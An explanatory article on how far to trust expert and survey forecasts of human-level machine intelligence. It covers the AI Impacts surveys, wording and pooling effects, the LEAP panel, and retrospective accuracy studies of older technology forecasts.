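# Expert predictions of human-level machine intelligence, and how far to trust them

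## What is being predicted, and when expert judgement deserves trust

Human-level machine intelligence is a hypothetical stage of artificial intelligence (AI) at which machines match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work or, on stricter definitions, at all work of any kind. Researchers have offered dates for it since the 1950s. In large surveys, experts now give it even odds of arriving by about the middle of this century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported 2047. In the newest round of that second survey, the year moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The heads of the leading AI companies expect even faster progress. How far to trust these dates depends partly on what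 the respondents thought they were predicting, and partly on whether knowing how to build AI helps people predict when it will reach human level.

### What counts as human level

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, using two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, working without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Respondents put the two events more than half a century apart, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

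Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers using a looser definition: a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

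A system that proves new theorems, drafts contracts and writes software better than professionals, but cannot repair a boiler, may well count as AGI. It is not HLMI, which covers every task, including boiler repair. Nor is full automation of labour complete while heating engineers have work that no machine can do. Automating that work requires cheap, dependable robotic hands that can work in a cramped cellar, and success at mathematics gives little idea of how long those will take to build. The dates forecast for AGI and HLMI could therefore be decades apart without any forecaster being mistaken.

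Some definitions of HLMI also set a lower bar. Müller and Bostrom required only a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Luke Muehlhauser, in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project last updated in 2016, made this easier to test. His definition requires the machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the official US list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. A machine could meet this definition and still be far too expensive to count under the one Grace and colleagues used. Muehlhauser adds that by the time a machine reaches human level in the last occupation on the list, it will probably be vastly better than people at many of the others, so there may never be a time when machines and people are equally capable overall.

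AI in December 2026 is already uneven in this way. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports results on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, graded by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 did not expect manual work to be the last that AI could do. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27.

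### How a forecast is scored

A forecast of a date should spread probability over many years. Its median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. *My AI Opinions*, for example, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Quoting only the median, 2034, leaves out that half of the probability lies between 2027 and 2045, and that another quarter lies after 2045 or on "never".

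Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone is not enough, since she could achieve it by quoting the yearly average every morning. The usual measure of accuracy, which also rewards telling wet days from dry ones, is the Brier score. For a single event it is

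(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 the worst possible.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 25%, and the event happens. Their scores are (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625, where lower is better. Both did worse than a forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25, but the 2% forecast scored much worse than the 25% one. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.0004 and 0.0625, so the 2% forecast would have scored only slightly better.

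That does not make 25% the right forecast. If events of this sort happen one time in fifty, always forecasting 2% gives an average squared error of about 0.02, and always forecasting 25% gives about 0.07. The higher forecast has the lower average error only if such events happen more than 13.5% of the time, which is the point halfway between the two forecasts. Finding out how often they happen takes many cases.

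HLMI will arrive at most once. The surveys' most quoted forecast, 50% by 2047, scores 0.25 whether or not HLMI exists by then, so no outcome can show it to have been right or wrong. Probabilities further from 50%, such as a 10% chance by 2027, do get an informative score, but only one, and in most cases decades late. Even then, judges may disagree about whether HLMI has arrived, as the Cybernews respondents already do about AGI.

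### When experience produces skill

If nobody can yet check the forecasts, we can only ask whether forecasting of this kind is a task experts tend to be good at. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked on that question together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating the errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied its successes, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

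They concluded that skilled judgement requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and enough practice with good feedback for a person to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, from signs that they could not at first describe and that in some cases had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A trader who picks stocks lacks the regular environment, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. An environment can be regular enough even when individual outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, any one bet may lose, but a good player's bets pay off over many hands. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound, because it comes largely from how coherent the evidence is, and weak evidence can be very coherent.

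In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) had earlier argued that research on expertise paid too little attention to the task being performed. He reviewed the evidence and found real skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are typical. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. By the same reasoning, a researcher's skill at designing AI systems is not evidence of skill at predicting when they will reach a given level.

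The best-known test of experts as long-range forecasters comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed specialists' predictions of political and economic events for about fifteen years. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated and experienced specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. They attribute this to the environment, arguing that if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody could have predicted. Their verdict that the task is "simply impossible" seems too strong, since failing to beat novices on one set of questions does not show that nobody could do better.

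Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments did identify people who predict better, though over shorter periods. These superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments, where questions usually resolve within months or about a year. They have no comparable record for events decades away. They also sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037.

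### HLMI forecasts against these conditions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) applied a checklist of ten task properties from this literature to predictions of human-level AI. They found one property clearly in the forecasters' favour, which was that everybody expects some errors.

Whether the environment is regular depends on what progress in AI consists of. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which means spending a lot of money and labour on known methods, from insight. Grind is fairly predictable, and their main example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom predict when a major problem will be solved, and in 2012 the age of this one was only a hint that a proof was not close. HLMI could be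 harder to date than a proof, because the hypothesis was clearly stated, whereas nobody knows which ideas HLMI still lacks, or whether it lacks any. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% think that current methods suffice.

A nurse can learn from hundreds of infants, but forecasters have no past case of HLMI to learn from. They can draw on the history of other technologies, but then they have to judge which technologies resemble this one, and that judgement is just as untested.

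When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, experts predicting AI got almost no feedback, which the two considered the most serious defect. That has changed for short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR, whose measurements decide the answer, added a new model to its results on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Someone who answers such questions every few months can learn from the results. It is doubtful that this learning carries over to a question about 2047, for the same reason that skill at forecasting temperature does not carry over to forecasting hail.

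The experts also disagree, which is another bad sign on the checklist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions probably do not come from the training. In conversation, Muehlhauser sometimes changed a colleague's mind about one step in the argument for a predicted date, but the date rarely moved, which suggests that the argument had not produced it. He suspected that the same might be true of his own predicted date.

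Experts can address these problems by breaking the question into parts, building an explicit model, or publishing interim predictions that others can check. Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly few of the forecasters in their database of past predictions had done so.

### Whether pooling helps

The main reply is that the aggregate of many predictions may be informative even when the individual predictions are not. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from the research group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, concedes that individual dates must often be wrong by decades, because they differ from one another by up to a century. But if each answer is the true date plus an independent personal error, averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of answers. If a typical respondent is off by 30 years, the average of the 1,714 answers to the HLMI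 question in 2023 would typically be off by less than one year.

But averaging does not remove errors that the respondents share, and there are good reasons to expect some. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to take up the subject, and AI Impacts guesses that surveying groups selected for optimism can bring the median forward by around two decades. Respondents also read the same things. Muehlhauser suspected that well-known extrapolations of computing power by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had shaped many expert opinions. If so, a thousand answers may contain far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. Grace and colleagues point out that small changes in a question's wording greatly change even the pooled answer, which should not happen if the crowd were converging on a date.

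The surveys still carry some information. Muehlhauser observes that experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, but they did not. He took this as weak evidence that HLMI would arrive this century, and in 2016 his own 70% interval for its arrival ran from 10 to 120 years away.

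## What surveys of AI researchers say, and how the wording changes the date

The most quoted date, 2047, comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has kept the questions almost identical so that readers can follow how opinion changes. But getting a single date from the survey requires choosing between questions and combining many answers, and some of those choices move the date by decades.

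### Who answers

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey received 738 responses. In 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses. It ran the newest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio reports that invitations went to 19,874 email addresses and that 2,052 people responded. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

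The table gives the year by which the pooled answers reach a 50% chance. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*2022 AI expert survey results*, the first announcement of the 2022 round, gave the year as 2059, and some accounts use that date. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts widened the pool of people it invited. The wider pool does not seem to be the reason, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

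The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the newest round. For comparison, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A low rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. To limit this bias, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague, describing the topic in 2023 only as "the future of AI progress".

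AI Impacts also checked who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and researchers who took their first degree in Asia at about 84%. Because this second group expects HLMI sooner than the rest, a sample that matched the invited population would probably have given a slightly earlier year.

Another gap, harder to measure, arises because AI Impacts finds people through their publications, and the companies that build the most advanced models publish less and less at these venues. Portfolio reports that the researchers themselves think staff of those companies are probably under-represented. If those staff share their chief executives' short timelines, the survey gives a later date than a poll of everyone in the field would. The gap may also grow from round to round, in which case opinion across the whole field has moved further than the table shows. None of this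 shows whether the missing people would forecast better.

### Every task, or every occupation

In the newest round, the 50% date for full automation of labour was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the date for full automation should be no later than the date for HLMI, but it was later in all four rounds.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered the question about HLMI and others the question about full automation, so the gap does not mean that anyone contradicted themselves. In 2023, the HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the full automation question received 774. Because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, the two groups should hold similar views. Chance cannot plausibly produce a gap this large in four consecutive rounds, so the difference between the questions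 must be the cause.

The HLMI and full automation questions differ in two ways besides the definition. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who fears a war or a ban might therefore give a later date for full automation, though the fear would have to be very strong to add half a century. The other difference is that, before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that too.

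This warm-up could easily push the answer later. Someone who has just decided that machines will not replace, say, midwives until 2110 can hardly say that they will replace everyone by 2047. The HLMI question has no such step, so a respondent may picture a very capable computer without considering the tasks that are hardest to automate. If that explains the gap, 2098 is the more considered answer. But naming real jobs may also make people think of unions, licences and customers, although the instructions say to consider feasibility and not adoption, and that would make 2098 the worse answer. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, and according to Portfolio the newest round has not settled it.

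In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the way to human level their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, which gives a third, indirect way to estimate a date. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because HLMI requires every area to reach human level, so the date depends on the slowest area rather than the median one. On the other hand, the projection may be too long because it assumes a constant speed, whereas 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area and only 17% said it had been slower.

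### Naming a year, or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Half the respondents are given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will be until HLMI is that likely. The other half are given numbers of years (10, 20 and 40) and estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible by then. Someone with a definite view would give matching answers in either form.

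In 2023, the pooled 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among people who named years and 34 years away among people who named probabilities. The raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, show a similar gap before any statistical processing. Among people who named years, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Among people who named probabilities, the median respondent gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance only at 40 years.

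The effect extends beyond HLMI. Among respondents asked how likely retail sales work was to be automated by a given year, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named a year before 2043. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

A likely explanation is that most respondents have no distribution worked out beforehand and build one when they see the question, guided by the numbers in it. A researcher who vaguely feels that HLMI is "a few decades off" can write "20 years" in one box or "30%" in the other without sensing a contradiction. Adamczewski mentions that a purist might describe expert opinion here as "undefined or unstable", rather than saying that experts disagree.

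The two effects of wording also add up. Respondents who named years for HLMI gave a pooled 50% chance by 2040. In the same survey, the median respondent who named probabilities for full automation gave a 10% chance by 2073. A writer could quote either figure as AI researchers' view on machines replacing human work.

Changes in wording have affected the shifts between rounds less than the dates themselves. Even the later HLMI figure from 2023, 34 years, was sooner than the 37 years from both question forms combined in 2022. Full automation also moved closer in both of the last two rounds. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date came one year nearer while the date for full automation moved 28 years further away, so the survey gave no clear sign of which way opinion was going.

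### How many answers become one date

Each respondent supplies three points, each a year with a probability attached. To get a probability for every other year, Grace and colleagues fit a curve called a gamma distribution to the three points. Two numbers control its shape, and a computer chooses the pair that brings the curve closest to what the respondent said. The researchers then average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, the pooled chance is

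F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It need not be the date of any actual respondent, or even close to one.

Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2050. If a fourth person joins and says 0%, the average falls to 150/4 = 37.5%, and the headline date moves to a later year. If the newcomer thinks HLMI is impossible and says 0% for every year, the average can never rise above 75%, even if the other three become certain that HLMI will arrive.

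Other ways of combining the same four answers give different results. The median of the first three is 50%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 30%, halfway between the two middle answers. Statisticians also sometimes convert forecasts to odds, multiply the odds, and take a root of the product. Chances of 90%, 50% and 10% are odds of 9 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. Their product is 1, and so is its cube root, which again gives a 50% chance. The fourth person's 0% is odds of zero, so including it makes the product zero and the combined chance 0%.

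| Method | Three people | With a fourth at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 50% | 37.5% |
| Median of the probabilities | 50% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 50% | 0% |

There is a serious argument for the method based on odds, even though it looks absurd here. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair, but the plain average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean gives extreme forecasts their full weight, which is right if the forecasters know something and wrong if they are merely overconfident. That distinction hardly matters in this survey, because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the combined result.

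Averaging the years instead of the probabilities fails for another reason. Years have no upper limit, so a few enormous answers raise the mean far above the median. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For full automation, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

That leaves the average and the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski chose the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether it is taken across years or across probabilities, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. The choice matters most at the ends of the curve. With the original averaging, the probability of HLMI reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, while that of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843. By 2500 most of the fitted curves for full automation are close to certainty, but enough remain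 low to hold the average down, as in the example of the fourth person.

When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the pooled result hardly changed, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Some were terrible, though, since a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot in general pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%.

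He treated HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His other changes have little effect on the 50% date, so nearly all of its move from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the full-automation answers.

Adamczewski's main reason is practical, because when researchers publish two results side by side, others can cite just one. Of the 20 works he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for human-level performance. Six gave only the earlier HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the date for full automation. He adds that AI Impacts already pools answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities, so it cannot object in principle to merging answers that differ because of wording.

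Still, there is little reason to think 2073 is a better forecast than 2047, because nobody was answering the combined question and the analyst chose the equal weights. The later date is right if thinking about particular occupations corrects a careless first answer, and the earlier date is right if it confuses people. The midpoint is right only if the two errors are about the same size. The combined figure does show how much of the precision of "2047" comes from leaving out half the evidence.

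The same analysis also shows much more clearly how far researchers disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the individual curves run from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, so a quarter of respondents are below 1%. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, respondents split into two camps, one near zero and one near certainty, so a pooled figure in between represents very few of them. Published charts can hide this disagreement. The band that Grace and colleagues draw around their average shows how precisely they measured that average, and it is narrow because they had so many respondents. According to Adamczewski, a band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

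### Other panels, other questions

The questions in earlier surveys differ too much for their results to extend the series backwards. Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 and discarded answers from anyone they had not invited. Their median of 2040 to 2050 is close to the newest AI Impacts date, but their definition of HLMI was much less demanding. Zhang and colleagues repeated the AI Impacts survey in 2019 but changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of their data is therefore not directly comparable.

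The most useful recent comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It puts new questions every month to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and also to superforecasters and members of the public. In the round of April and May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

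- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

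Those years leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' probability is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, which puts their overall 50% date in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians of separate answers, but it shows that LEAP's 2050 and the AI Impacts date of 2042 are further apart than they look.

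The difference is odd because LEAP's AGI is in most respects easier to achieve than HLMI. LEAP's definition doesn't require robots, and it allows the AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to cost more than a person. LEAP's experts also answered more than a year later, after further progress. But they are a different group, and they were forecasting what the panel will agree on, which is a slightly different question.

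The Forecasting Research Institute has good reason to ask about agreement, because forecasts of AGI can't be scored unless someone decides whether it has arrived, and the panel can decide by vote. But a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 may think her colleagues will take several more years to admit it. It is also somewhat unclear who would vote, because *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's paper, describes a three-year project, while the question runs to 2100.

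Questions of this kind are also easy to misread. A panellist who expects a quarter of her colleagues to describe progress as rapid will answer 25% when asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", even if she thinks rapid progress is almost impossible. The institute itself confused the expected share with the probability of rapid progress when it reported early LEAP results, and it revised both the report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the error. The AGI question is less easily misread because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answer is still a forecast about a vote.

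Researchers give much earlier dates when the definition is looser. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists. According to Playtech, another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so about two thirds thought it already existed or would within five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. With 103 respondents the percentages are rough, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between these answers and LEAP's. The poll's definition required only the level of a well-trained person, while LEAP's requires near-top performance in every non-physical occupation.

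### Experts and the public

In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI and robotics specialists and people outside the field similar questions. The specialists typically expected human-level machines decades later than the non-specialists. A natural explanation was that knowing the technical obstacles makes people more cautious.

LEAP now finds the opposite. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among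 people who answered both in mid-2025 and in spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

Walsh and the institute surveyed different people and asked them different questions, which may partly explain the reversal. Still, the reversal is evidence against the idea that expertise reliably makes people either more cautious or more excited about AI.

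The experts' answers about impact also seem to conflict with their answers about AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Yet their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) that the panel will have recognised AGI by 2039. Perhaps they think AI can transform society without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI, or that the panel will be slow to recognise it. Or, like the respondents who named years and those who named probabilities, they may not have checked one answer against the other.

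### Measuring opinion is not measuring accuracy

A larger sample, a better response rate and more careful pooling all make a survey a better measure of what researchers believe, but they do not make those beliefs more accurate about when HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. It defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a reasonable argument for consulting the survey, but it would hold even if the dates were wrong by decades.

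How the answers change between surveys gives some indirect evidence of their quality. A forecaster who expects to bring her date forward next year ought to bring it forward now, so good forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey and another five years earlier in the next. Both shifts could be responses to surprising news, such as the launch of ChatGPT in the year before the 2023 survey. They could also mean that researchers were slow to take account of what they had already seen.

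The dates for narrower tasks make it harder to explain the change in the HLMI date by news of AI progress alone. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and their dates moved earlier by only one year on average, with 11 moving later. Of the 18 tasks it had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates by 2023, although the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. If respondents had based the HLMI date on the steps AI still has to master, it probably would not have moved earlier while the dates for most of those tasks moved later. It seems more like a general impression of how fast the field is moving, which could be right, but the survey provides no way to check. The task forecasts can be checked sooner, because respondents expected AI to do most of the tasks within ten years.

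## Old technology forecasts checked decades later

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level machine intelligence yet, but the deadlines for many older forecasts about other technologies have passed. A few researchers have counted how many of those forecasts came true. Their results range from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from how they counted.

### Technology in general

In 1967 the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright reassessed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight technologists and futurists rated each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant that it had not happened yet but still might, and 5 meant roughly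 "what were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2017).

The panel rated the pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to homes among the highest, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining near the bottom. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

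Muehlhauser was more struck by Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they presumably put everything on the main list above that. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% of the items came true, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have earned a better score of 0.25. Muehlhauser acknowledges that they may have meant something weaker, but he thinks they were hugely overconfident.

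A larger check began as a project for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline to compare new forecasting methods against. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, first checked 310 forecasts. For an extended version in 2012, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, dropped those that were too vague or incomplete, and were able to check 1,055 of the rest against later records.

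In the journal article *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, field, country and type of publication, affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

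*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a test that counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003, and one for 2010 between 2004 and 2016. By this test, 38 to 39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did, even though they had a wider window. By the same test, the 2047 date that AI researchers gave in 2023 for HLMI would succeed if HLMI arrived between about 2040 and 2054.

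Fye and colleagues found that experts had the highest share of forecasts whose events happened, while quantitative methods came closest on the date. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This makes sense if experts know what is feasible and who is working on it, while the date depends on budgets, customers and regulators. If the same holds for AI, researchers' broad agreement that human-level machines are possible deserves more trust than the dates they give. But the experts and the quantitative methods were not tested on the same events. Fitting a trend requires years of measurements, and things that people have measured for years may simply be easier to date.

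Forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. This is perhaps only weak evidence against the common belief that technologists are always too optimistic. If the comparison covers only events that had occurred, it misses the most optimistic forecasts, because an event that still has not happened has no date to compare with the predicted one.

Kott and Perconti's own study had a much more favourable result. They extracted 81 statements about technology from 1990s publications on warfare around 2020, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in the fields they knew, and each statement received at least four ratings. The average rating was 0.76, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true").

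Forecasts about information technology were again more accurate. The 38 statements about sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Statements about weapons fired at targets in plain view averaged only 0.50. Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious, but they quote Albright's suggestion that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers and communications equipment steadily improving and getting cheaper. Forecasters predicting hibernation had no similar trend to use.

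| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | up to 33 | good rating from eight judges | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | technology events | up to 10 | within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | technology events | 11 or more | within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | available anywhere by 2020 | 0.76 on average |

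The 14% and 0.76 figures differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions. Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if, in 2020 or earlier, any developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use, so a forecast did not have to get the year right. If a technology was forecast for 2020 but appeared in 2003, they counted the forecast as a full success, while Fye and colleagues would probably have counted it as a failure.

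Some of the 81 statements also contradict each other. One predicts an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another says that no ground or air platform will have electromagnetic guns. Two statements about lasers conflict in a similar way. One statement in each pair was almost certain to be right whatever happened. But Kott and Perconti also made the test harder for the forecasters by removing every condition such as "if research goes well" and leaving a flat assertion.

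Kott and Perconti did not try to count the technologies that arrived but that nobody had predicted, which they call a profound limitation. They ran the US Army Research Laboratory, and they concluded that technology forecasts are useful for deciding what long-term research to fund. They repeated the figure of "76% or better" for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

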